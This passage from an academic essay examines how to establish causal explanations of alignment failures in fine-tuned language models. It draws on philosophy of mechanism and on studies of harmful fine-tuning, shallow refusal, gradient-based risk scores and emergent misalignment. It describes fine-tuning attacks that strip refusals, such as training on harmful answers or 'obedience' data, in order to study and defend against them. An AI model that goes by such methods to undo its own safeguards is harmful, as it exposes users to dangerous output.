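*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates this difference with a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. Biologists can explain how worms came to have the reflex by describing their evolution and development. They can also explain how the reflex works by tracing the signal from touch-sensitive neurons to muscles. In a language model, the first kind of explanation ends with the final parameters that training produces, and the second starts from those parameters to explain how the model produces each answer.

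A training-dynamics explanation describes how training produced a failure, but most interpretability results are about how the trained model works. A full explanation of an alignment failure therefore needs evidence for two links, one from the training data and settings to a change inside the model, and one from that change to the harmful answers. When Wang and colleagues suppressed the "toxic persona", for example, they tested only the second link.

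The first link has its own steps, because training is itself an organised sequence of changes and so fits the definition of a mechanism. Someone who attributes a failure to an early gradient spike has to show which parameters the spike changed and that later training didn't reverse those changes.

### Does a part belong to the mechanism?

Fine-tuning changes many components of a model, and most of these changes may have nothing to do with refusal. Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) offers neuroscientists a test he calls mutual manipulability for identifying the relevant parts. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) quote it in full in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. A part's activity is relevant to a system's behaviour if researchers can change that behaviour by intervening on the part, and can change the part's activity by manipulating the system's behaviour. If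 they can do neither, the part is irrelevant.

In a bottom-up experiment on the worm, researchers can silence a touch neuron and see whether the animal still backs away when touched, or stimulate the neuron and see whether it backs away untouched. In a top-down experiment, they touch the worm and record the neuron. For a language model, the bottom-up equivalent is to suppress or boost an activation and count refusals. The top-down equivalent is to send harmful requests and record the activation.

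Recording a system's activity without intervening on it can mislead researchers about its mechanism. Blood flow in parts of the brain rises while people perform mental tasks, but Craver notes that preventing the rise does not stop people from performing the tasks. He concludes that blood flow is not part of the mechanism. Millière and Buckner similarly warn that probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, can detect information that the model does not use. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of the word.

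Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), argue that the top-down half of Craver's test is impossible. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists partly of certain cells losing water pressure. A proper intervention on the folding would have to affect these cells only through the folding. But nothing can change the folding without changing some of the processes that make it up, and the folding does not cause its own parts to change. A touch therefore affects the folding and the cells by separate routes, which makes it fat-handed. The same holds for every manipulation of a whole, so Craver's test, combined with Woodward's original definition of an intervention, would imply that no mechanism has any parts.

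Baumgartner and Gebharter propose using this unavoidable fat-handedness as evidence. If every known cause of the folding also affects the cells, the best explanation is that what happens in the cells is part of the folding. This evidence is only inductive, since someone might later find a cause of the folding that doesn't affect the cells.

Craver and colleagues instead redescribe what the top-down experiment manipulates. They treat the whole as a process with an input, such as a touch on the worm's head, and an output, such as movement backwards. Someone who touches the worm intervenes on the input, which is separate from the neuron and comes before it fires. Researchers then have to show that the neuron lies causally between input and output. Four results are together sufficient:

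1. When researchers supply the input but block the part, the output changes or disappears.
2. When they stimulate the part directly, the output occurs.
3. When they supply the input and the output occurs, the part is active.
4. The activity that they block or stimulate matches, in kind and amount, the activity that they record when the process runs normally.

Brushing the worm's head makes a touch neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill that neuron, but brushing the head cannot kill it, so the matching requirement excludes this case. A similar mismatch could undermine an explanation that links training to a failure. Suppose large gradients weaken some activation by 10%, and removing the activation stops the model from refusing. Both findings could be correct even if the model still refuses after a 10% reduction. To connect them, researchers would have to set the activation to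 the value that training produced.

A part can fail the revised test and still belong to the mechanism. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the axle between the pedals, is essential, but nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating it. Removing one kidney may have no measurable effect on the concentration of the blood, because the other kidney takes over. Similarly, if a model had two components that could each produce a refusal, it might still refuse after either one was removed.

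Baumgartner and Casini object that a test with these exceptions cannot exclude any part, not even the blood flow that Craver wanted to exclude. They also argue that it turns the relation between part and whole into ordinary causation, whereas Craver meant to describe a different relation. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, accepts that the original test fails and examines two proposed repairs, so the dispute is still open.

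Another of Baumgartner and Casini's objections applies to alignment failures. Touching the worm changes only the input to its reflex. Changing the reflex itself would require rewiring the worm's brain, and fine-tuning is a rewiring in this sense. Sending harmful requests to a fine-tuned model can show how it arrives at its answers, but the explanation must also cover why the same requests now get different answers. Researchers therefore have to run the same tests on the model from before fine-tuning and compare the results.

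### How much of the failure does the part carry?

Craver and colleagues regard a part that lies between input and output as a kind of mediator, and mediation can be partial. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's failure rate on harmful requests from 5% to 65%, and researchers suspect it does so by weakening a particular activation. When they hold that activation at its value from before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model's failure rate drops to 15%.

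Let $F(x,m)$ be the failure rate in percent. Here $x$ is 1 if the model has had the fine-tuning and 0 if not, and $m$ is 1 if the activation has its new value and 0 if it has its old one. The results are then

$$F(1,1)-F(0,0)=60,\qquad F(1,0)-F(0,0)=10,\qquad F(1,1)-F(1,0)=50$$

Fine-tuning adds 60 points in total. It still adds 10 when the activation stays as it was, so those 10 come by some other route. The other 50 do not necessarily come through the activation.

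That conclusion holds only if the activation and the other effects of fine-tuning do not interact, meaning that weakening the activation adds the same number of points whatever else has changed. The 50 points come from a comparison within the fine-tuned model, where all the other changes are already in place. Checking for interaction takes a fourth measurement, $F(0,1)$, the failure rate of the original model with only the activation set to its new value. Here are two results that would be equally compatible with the other three numbers:

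| | $F(0,1)$ | Activation alone | Other changes alone | Only with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 55% | 50 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| Strong interaction | 10% | 5 points | 10 points | 45 points |

The strong interaction could arise if fine-tuning weakened the activation and also taught the model to answer every request directly. If only the activation were weakened, the model might mostly give vague answers that the judge scores as safe. Most of the harmful answers would then require both changes. Some statisticians would still count the 45 shared points as mediated, because they disappear when the activation keeps its old value, even though weakening the activation alone doesn't produce them.

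This may not matter to a developer who only wants to repair the model, since restoring the activation lowers the failure rate by 50 points in either case. But it matters for the explanation, because under strong interaction, weakening the activation in the original model would have done little harm. The opposite error is also possible. If fine-tuning created two routes to failure and either was enough, blocking one would leave the failure rate near 65%, and a real mediator would appear to have no effect. All these calculations also assume that holding the activation fixed has no side effects on refusal.

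### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally takes evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from a confounder, which knowledge of the mechanism can help to rule out. A known mechanism may make no overall difference if another mechanism cancels its effect.

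One of Russo and Williamson's cases is Ignaz Semmelweis, who had doctors in a Vienna hospital wash their hands in chlorinated lime in 1847 and saw deaths from childbed fever fall sharply. Many doctors did not accept his explanation until the germ theory of disease supplied a mechanism. Russo and Williamson take such cases as evidence that medicine requires evidence of a mechanism before it accepts a cause. Critics reply that the doctors should not have waited, since the fall in deaths was already good evidence.

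Critics such as Jeremy Howick also stress how often plausible mechanisms mislead. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. In a large randomised trial in the late 1980s, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

Phyllis Illari argued in 2011 that the thesis is ambiguous. It might require two methods, such as a trial and a laboratory study, or only evidence that supports two conclusions, however researchers obtained it. The second reading is easier to accept but requires much less, since a good trial could itself be evidence that some mechanism exists, even if nobody knows its parts.

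For fine-tuning, the critics seem right that a causal claim doesn't require a known mechanism. If repeated runs with good matched controls showed that smaller updates preserve refusal, it would be unreasonable to wait until someone had found the relevant activations before calling update size a cause. But researchers can rarely change gradients without changing something else, and in those cases evidence of mechanism helps. If clipping preserves refusal, measurements inside the model can help show whether it protected the activations behind "I cannot" or reduced how much the model learned overall.

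### What philosophers ask of explanations of neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to structures that exist in it, trace the causal steps from input to output, and be open to refutation. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer.

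A rule could predict exactly which harmful requests a fine-tuned model would answer and still misdescribe every step inside the model. For example, two children may both answer 12 when asked for 3 times 4, one from memory and the other by adding. A description of the adding would predict both answers but would be wrong about how the child who remembered the answer got it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their programme depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. Nguyen is less confident, because networks may carry out computations that have no short or comprehensible description. If refusal were such a computation, researchers could still show by intervention that a certain activation matters, but they could not fully explain how it leads to the answer.

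Explanatory faithfulness concerns only how a trained model works, so an explanation could fully meet the standard without mentioning training. A similar standard for explanations of training would compare the steps in the explanation with the steps in the training run. For example, if someone claims that a model refuses less often because early updates weakened an activation, checkpoints from that run should show the activation weakening during those updates, before refusals decline.

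## What can correlations with gradients and divergences show?

Researchers rarely have checkpoints that link each training step to the activations behind a refusal. More often they have a few curves that move together, such as the gradient norm at each token position and the attack success rate (ASR) at several checkpoints. The best-known example comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues, whose explanation of why models stop refusing became a template for later work.

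### Measurements on the first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using 64 examples per gradient step. The ASR rose within a few steps:

| Gradient steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 1.5% | 22.4% | 76.4% | 87.9% |

Qi, Panda and colleagues measured the loss, the gradient norm and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the aligned original at each token position. They computed the loss and gradient norm on the 100 training answers, and the KL divergence on the fine-tuned model's answers to 330 harmful test requests. All three were much higher on the first few tokens than on later ones. The researchers conclude that large gradients on the early tokens quickly push the start of the model's answers away from refusal, which makes the alignment easy to undo.

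These curves come from four measurements of one training run. The attack success rate (ASR) rose at every measurement, so anything else that rose each time, including the number of training steps, has a perfect rank correlation with it. If the loss on the fiftieth token fell throughout, it would correlate just as strongly with the ASR as anything measured on the first token.

### How much of the pattern is arithmetic?

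A language model computes a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If the model gives the training token probability $p$, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's own logit has size $1-p$:

| Probability of the training token | Loss | Size of the logit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
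| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |

An aligned model might give "Sure" a probability of 0.01 as the first word of an answer to a harmful request. The loss and the logit gradient on that token will then be high at the start of training, whatever happens to refusal later. Both are lower on the words that follow "Sure, here is how to" because those words are easier to predict. Training a model to begin every recipe with "Ahoy" would produce the same peak at the first word but probably wouldn't affect refusal.

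The height of a gradient peak carries some information that the loss does not. When the target token's probability is below 0.01, further drops keep raising the loss but barely change the gradient with respect to the logits. The probability also does not fully determine the gradient with respect to the parameters, which depends on how strongly each parameter affects the logits, and this varies with the text.

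The divergence follows from the behaviour in a similar way. Suppose the aligned model opens with a refusal 97% of the time and the fine-tuned model does so 5% of the time. Counting only two outcomes, refusal and anything else, the divergence at the first token is

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.97}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.03}\approx 3.1$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Distinguishing individual tokens within the two groups can only raise this number. Any process that changed the openings this much would thus produce a first-token divergence of at least 3.1, because the refusals have gone. A high value cannot favour one account of how they went over another.

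The low divergence on later tokens is more informative, since it isn't mathematically necessary. At the twentieth token, both models are continuing the same harmful text, and the divergence would have been large if the aligned model had put a high probability on breaking off. Experiments also found that the aligned model often continues a harmful answer once it has begun. When Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original aligned model produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens supplied it did so in 57.0%. They also tested the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. It answered 68.6% of the harmful requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when its answers had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Because these experiments intervened on the opening, they are good evidence that the opening affects what follows, but they don't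 test whether large gradients changed the opening.

Qi, Panda and colleagues also trained the model further on examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Afterwards its divergence from the pretrained model was much higher on later tokens, which they take as a positive sign that the alignment reached deeper. But the examples taught the model to refuse up to 100 tokens into a harmful answer, so higher divergence there mainly confirms that the training worked on text of that kind. Divergence also doesn't show the direction of a change, so it would also rise if the model lapsed into gibberish after twenty tokens or gave more dangerous instructions than before. The retrained model's lower ASR under attacks unlike its training examples is better evidence that the alignment reached deeper.

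### Scoring training examples by their gradients

Later studies compare the gradients of different training examples, which comes closer to explaining why one dataset damages refusal more than another. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, and computed each example's gradient norm before any fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two models on the 3,000 examples with the largest norms, the 3,000 closest to the median, or 3,000 chosen at random.

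| ASR after training | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random sample | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Here the gradient norm predicts harm before training starts. But the experiment changed which examples the models saw, and those examples differed in more than their gradients. Bach and colleagues describe the high-gradient examples as mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, where the dataset's answer is only a word or two but the aligned model would have written at length. Training on terse answers might weaken refusal for reasons that have little to do with gradient size.

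Short answers get high scores partly because training code usually averages the loss over the tokens of an answer. Suppose the first token has probability 0.01 and every later token 0.9. The average loss is 2.36 for a two-token answer and 0.15 for a hundred-token answer. The unlikely first token has a weight of 1/2 in the short answer and 1/100 in the long one, which can also make the gradient norm larger for the short answer.

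If the size of the gradients itself caused the damage, clipping them should help. Bach and colleagues tested this while training Qwen-2.5-7B on four tasks in a row. The average attack success rate was 36.7% with ordinary training, 31.2% with clipping, 31.1% with a random fifth of the data and 10.2% with the fifth that had moderate gradients. They infer that the problem comes from particular examples and not purely from gradient size. Their clipping test is weaker than it looks because they used AdamW, which largely undoes any constant rescaling of the gradients. If clipping shrank the gradients by a similar factor at every step, it would hardly have shortened the path the weights took during training.

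Bach and colleagues suggest that high-gradient examples pull the model back towards its pretrained state. As evidence, they report that the Qwen model trained on these examples diverged from the pretrained model by 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the one trained on moderate-gradient examples. They also compared gradients with the direction from the aligned parameters back to the pretrained ones, using only the 1,000 dimensions that alignment had changed most. In the last layer of Llama, the average similarity was 0.104 for high-gradient examples and 0.102 for moderate ones. That difference is statistically significant but too small to explain much, and they call the analysis preliminary.

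Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, put such scores to a harder test. They ranked a dataset by each score, took five groups of 1,000 examples from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. A good score should give an ASR that falls from one group to the next. One of the older methods they tested, Bi-Anchor, compares an example's gradient with the gradients of harmful and safe reference examples. Their own score measures whether an example's update points towards a "danger" direction, which they obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data, or towards a "safety" direction from further alignment training:

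$$\text{score}(z)=\sum_m\left\langle\frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|},\;\hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle$$

Here $\Delta W_m(z)$ is the change that one step on example $z$ would make to block $m$ of the network, and each $\hat V$ is a direction of length 1. Dividing by the length of the update removes its size, which otherwise favours short answers. On Dolly, the results included these:

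| Score and model | Riskiest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-Anchor, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.6% | 50.4% | 35.6% | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| Bi-Anchor, Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| New score, Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| New score without normalisation, Qwen3-8B | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.6% |

Bi-Anchor ranks the groups perfectly by risk for Llama, but for Qwen the group it rates riskiest is the safest. With the new score, the attack success rate fell from the group rated riskiest to the group rated safest in 10 of 12 settings. Keeping the norm of each example's update in the formula destroyed this order. If that norm were what damaged refusal, removing it should have made the forecasts worse.

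Scores computed on Llama also ordered the groups correctly for Qwen, and vice versa. This is impressive prediction, but a gradient inside Llama cannot cause anything inside Qwen, so the score must reflect some property of the examples that affects both models, which it doesn't identify. The score also depends on some advance knowledge of the outcome, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues compute it at parameter settings where they had found safety to be especially sensitive. At a less sensitive setting, the riskiest group's attack success rate fell from 71.3% to 38.4% and the groups no longer followed the predicted order.

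The same paper tracks whole training runs and finds that models move steadily along the danger direction as their safety scores decline. Adding the direction to the original parameters also makes the model less safe, which is interventional evidence that the direction matters. The size of the movement is harder to interpret. Going from 3,000 to 50,000 training examples increased the movement from about 8 to 12 and made safety much worse, but it also increased the number of steps from 3,750 to 62,500, since each run made ten passes through the data with eight examples per step. In one Qwen run, most of the movement came early while safety declined only slightly, and safety collapsed after the movement had slowed.

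The angle between gradients is similarly more informative about a single step than about a whole run. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which safety training harms reasoning. It shows that, to a first approximation, a small safety step lowers reasoning performance when the safety and reasoning gradients have a negative inner product. Its bound on the total loss also includes the sum of the squared step lengths, so performance can decline even if the gradients never conflict.

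### Signals that did not track misalignment

Turner and colleagues reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that emergent misalignment appeared with a sharp transition during training, visible in the gradient norm and in the direction the parameters moved. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues looked for the same candidate signals while making one model misaligned, realigning it and misaligning it again.

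The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 finance questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices called adapters. One set-up had a single minimal adapter, and the other had larger adapters throughout the network. Some runs trained on risky, then safe, then risky answers, and others on safe, then risky, then safe. To measure misalignment, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o-mini score them, using the usual cut-offs for alignment and coherence.

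The gradient norm showed no clear spike apart from one near step 200, which they call spurious. It was lower on safe data than on risky data. They also measured how sharply the adapter's path turned. With $v_t$ for the adapter's parameters at step $t$, the measure is

$$c_t=\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\big)$$

which is −1 on a straight path and +1 where the path doubles back. It spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase but not in the later phases, and Rao and colleagues found no correlation between the spike and misalignment. Otherwise the measure rose and fell in waves whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

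Rao and colleagues conclude that the model's apparent rapid realignment was largely an effect of answer length. In their initial results, risky data misaligned the model at once, about 40 safe examples greatly reduced the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky data. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, a second round of risky data did misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

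Answer length may also have affected the gradients. Rao and colleagues took the lower gradient norms on safe data to mean that such data require weaker updates. If those measurements used the original, longer answers, averaging the loss over more tokens could have lowered the norms by itself.

*An Emergent Mirage* covers one base model and mentions no repeat runs with other seeds. Its discussion of the spike compares a path from the single-adapter set-up with misalignment scores from the larger one. This evidence is enough to reject the claim that a spike always marks the onset of misalignment, but not to show that gradients played no part. A gradual change could have caused the misalignment without producing a spike. The length result is stronger than the spike result because the behaviour changed when Rao and colleagues changed the length.

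### How the outcome measure can create a correlation

A training variable can also correlate with a failure rate because it affects the measurement. Studies of emergent misalignment, for example, usually drop incoherent answers before computing the rate. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent answers, 10 of them misaligned, and more aggressive training then makes 50 of the aligned answers incoherent. The reported rate rises from 10% to 20%, although the number of misaligned answers is the same. Anything that increases with aggressive training, such as the distance the parameters move, will then appear to predict misalignment.

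Keeping incoherent answers causes a different problem. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Some then replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard 3, an automatic safety judge, marked many of these replies unsafe. Qwen-8B's measured harmfulness rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on multiple-choice science questions. In Qwen-4B, measured harm rose with the perplexity of the answers, which is higher for less coherent text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge had scored a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

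This matters for gradient scores because examples with terse answers also tend to have large gradients. If these examples teach a model to reply "B" to everything and the judge labels "B" unsafe, gradient norm will predict the ASR even though the model produces no harmful text. It is unclear whether this happened in Bach and colleagues' runs, so a sample of the answers is worth checking by hand.

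The choice of test requests can reverse a conclusion. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-8B on school mathematics, it was less harmful than the original model on one benchmark and more harmful on another. They found that harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes over the data and then declined. A quantity that grows with every pass would therefore correlate positively with harmfulness in a short study and perhaps negatively in a longer one.

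Cut-offs can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a judge's alignment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls steadily during training. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30.

| Average alignment score | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers counted as misaligned | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

The misalignment rate climbs fastest around the middle of this decline, although nothing special happened there. A gradient spike at about the same time would look like the trigger. A cut-off also magnifies noise when there are few test questions. The 2026 paper *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* calls a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned, and its test has 72 questions. If all the answers are usable, the fifth misaligned answer changes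 a checkpoint's label from safe to dangerous.

The cut-off often changes the size of an effect more than its direction. Schreiber and Goldstein compared average alignment scores with the share of answers below a cut-off, and the two methods agreed on all 23 combinations of model and seed. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cut-offs to the same scores from 75 training runs. More than 96% of the runs moved in the same direction at every cut-off.

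Checking the judge against people is just as useful. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies misalignment caused by harmful examples in a prompt, had people label 320 answers without knowing which condition each came from. The judge flagged 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and correctly passed 99% of the others. If the true rates of misalignment in two conditions were 40% and 10%, a judge with those error rates would measure about 35% and 10%. Judge errors could create a difference where none exists only if they were more frequent in one condition than in another, as Llama Guard's were with one-letter replies.

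Even with a sound judge, a misalignment rate needs a baseline for comparison. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless aesthetic preferences, and 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) met the standard criterion for emergent misalignment. They compare this with the 4.0% that another study reported after training on deliberately misaligned code. Their result doesn't show whether weaker safeguards, lost ability or something else produced the 5.9%.

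Domingues and colleagues measured ability separately from misalignment in eight models. Ministral-3-14B showed the most misalignment and also lost the most ability, 6.7 percentage points on average, so part of its misalignment score may reflect worse answers rather than changed values. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability, 5.9 points, but showed well under half the misalignment. Lost ability alone therefore can't explain the differences between models, but researchers who don't measure it could easily attribute its effects to a gradient.

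### An earlier search for predictive measures

Machine-learning researchers faced a similar problem in explaining generalisation, meaning how well a network performs on data it was not trained on. They had proposed dozens of quantities that might explain it, including the size of the parameters and the sharpness of the loss (how fast the loss rises when the parameters move slightly). Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 of them in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), using over 10,000 trained networks.

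As well as computing a correlation across all the networks, they compared networks that differed in only one setting and checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. They did this because a setting such as the learning rate could affect both a measure and generalisation. Several well-known measures based on parameter size did badly, while some measures of sharpness did well.

Dziugaite and colleagues replied in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that a measure can predict well on average and still fail completely in some cases. A measure that explains generalisation should work whichever setting one changes, so they looked at each measure's worst case. For every measure they tested, there was some change of setting for which it always predicted the wrong direction. Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*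 (2023) that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation in modern networks. It correlated instead with settings such as the learning rate, which could help or harm generalisation depending on the task.

Gradient scores for safety have shown the same weakness. Bi-Anchor worked on one of Llama and Qwen and failed on the other, but an average over the two would hide this and make it look mediocre. A paper that proposes a new training variable should report the result in its worst setting along with the average.

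### When a correlation supports a causal claim

Correlations are most informative when the variation between runs is random. If a team randomly assigns learning rates to runs, a correlation between learning rate and ASR is good evidence that the learning rate affects ASR. It is weaker evidence about gradient norm, which the learning rate also affects. To study the norm, the team can hold every setting fixed and compare runs that differ only in their random seed. The settings then can't confound the comparison, although the order of the examples still might. This takes more runs than most papers report. With ten runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

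Where the variation is not random, researchers can measure likely confounders and adjust for them. Suppose that across many datasets gradient norm correlates with ASR at 0.60, and that shortness of answers correlates with gradient norm at 0.80 and with ASR at 0.75. The correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of length is

$$\frac{0.60-0.80\times0.75}{\sqrt{(1-0.80^2)(1-0.75^2)}}=0$$

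If shortness correlated with each of them at only 0.50, a correlation of 0.47 would remain after adjusting for length, so length could not fully explain the original correlation. Adjustment cannot account for unmeasured confounders, and it can also remove a real effect if the adjusted variable lies on the causal path. For example, if large gradients destroy refusal by weakening an activation, adjusting for that activation would make the gradients look irrelevant.

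A dose-response relation, in which more of the supposed cause goes with more of the effect, is harder to produce by accident than a single difference. One example is the steady fall in ASR across Wang, Zhang and colleagues' five groups. But a confounder can also change steadily across groups. If each group has slightly longer answers than the one before, length alone could produce the trend. A missing dose-response relation doesn't rule out a cause either, since refusal may survive moderate changes and then collapse.

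Forecasting the results of new runs guards against choosing a measure because it happened to fit. Researchers should fix the measure, checkpoint, judge and cut-off before training, then test models and datasets that played no part in the choice. If the confounders are related to the measure as before, a successful forecast supports only the claim that the measure predicts the failure. Forecasts are more informative when the rival causes would have different effects, such as when long answers have large gradients and short answers have small ones. The long answers should then weaken refusal more if the gradient norm is the cause, and the short ones should if brevity is.

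## What does retraining with one thing changed show?

In controlled retraining, researchers repeat a training run with one feature of the procedure changed and the data held fixed. If the model keeps refusing after one run but not after the other, the change caused the difference, as long as nothing else changed and the gap is too large to be chance. After their token measurements, Qi, Panda and colleagues ran two retraining experiments. They trained a model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer, and separately limited how far fine-tuning could shift the first five tokens.

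### Refusing later in the answer

For the first experiment, they collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on them. Half the time the model saw only the request and learned to refuse as usual. The other half, it also saw the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, with $k$ chosen at random from 1 to 100, and learned to refuse from that point. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in harmless requests with answers that the model itself had written before the extra training. The loss was

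$$0.2\;\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+0.8\;\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ the start of its harmful answer, $r$ the refusal, and $x'$ and $y'$ a harmless request and its answer.

When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model's attack success rate (ASR) was 42.1% and the retrained model's was 2.8%. Any extra safety training might have had this effect, so they also varied how deep into the harmful answer the training examples went:

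| Deepest training example | 5 tokens supplied | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

The five-token version is close to a matched control for the 100-token version, since both used the same requests, refusals and settings. The two did equally well when the supplied opening was five tokens long, but the five-token version did much worse at 40 tokens. The depth of the examples therefore matters, as well as the amount of safety training. Some protection still spread beyond the trained depth, since even the five-token version lowered the attack success rate at 40 tokens by 15 points.

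These tests supply the opening of a response to a finished model. A training-dynamics explanation also has to account for what happens when someone fine-tunes the deeper model. It held up well after fine-tuning on harmless data. When both models were trained on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, the deeper model's ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. But fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised the deeper model's ASR to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original.

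If shallow refusal were the only reason harmful fine-tuning works, the deeper model should have resisted it. It did not, because a harmful training answer trains the model at every position and can undo late refusals along with early ones. The partial protection is also hard to attribute to depth, because Qi, Panda and colleagues report fine-tuning tests only for the 100-token version. The extra safety training might have made the model more robust at any depth.

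### Holding the first tokens in place

The second experiment changed the loss used in fine-tuning:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ is the strength of the constraint at position $t$. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient with each token's part multiplied by a weight. If $\rho_t$ is the probability that the model now gives the training token, divided by the probability that the aligned model gave it, the weight is

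$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training, $\rho_t$ is 1 and so is the weight, however strong the constraint. As training makes a token more probable, its weight falls:

| Token's probability compared with the aligned model | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 50 times | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.0008 |

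With $\Delta_t=-\log\rho_t$, each token contributes $\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t})$ to the loss. When $\beta_t$ is very small, this is approximately $\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log 2+\Delta_t$, which differs from the ordinary loss only by a constant, so training proceeds as if there were no constraint.

When $\beta_t$ is very large, the contribution approaches $2\max(\Delta_t,0)$. This is zero unless the token is less probable than it was in the aligned model, so raising its probability above that level doesn't reduce the loss further. Probabilities add up to 1, so the model can't raise one token's probability without lowering another's. If every token can occur in the data, the loss therefore reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities match the aligned model's.

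Qi, Panda and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They tested the loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. Before fine-tuning, both models had an ASR below 2%. The "obedience" data in the table are 100 examples that train the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent.

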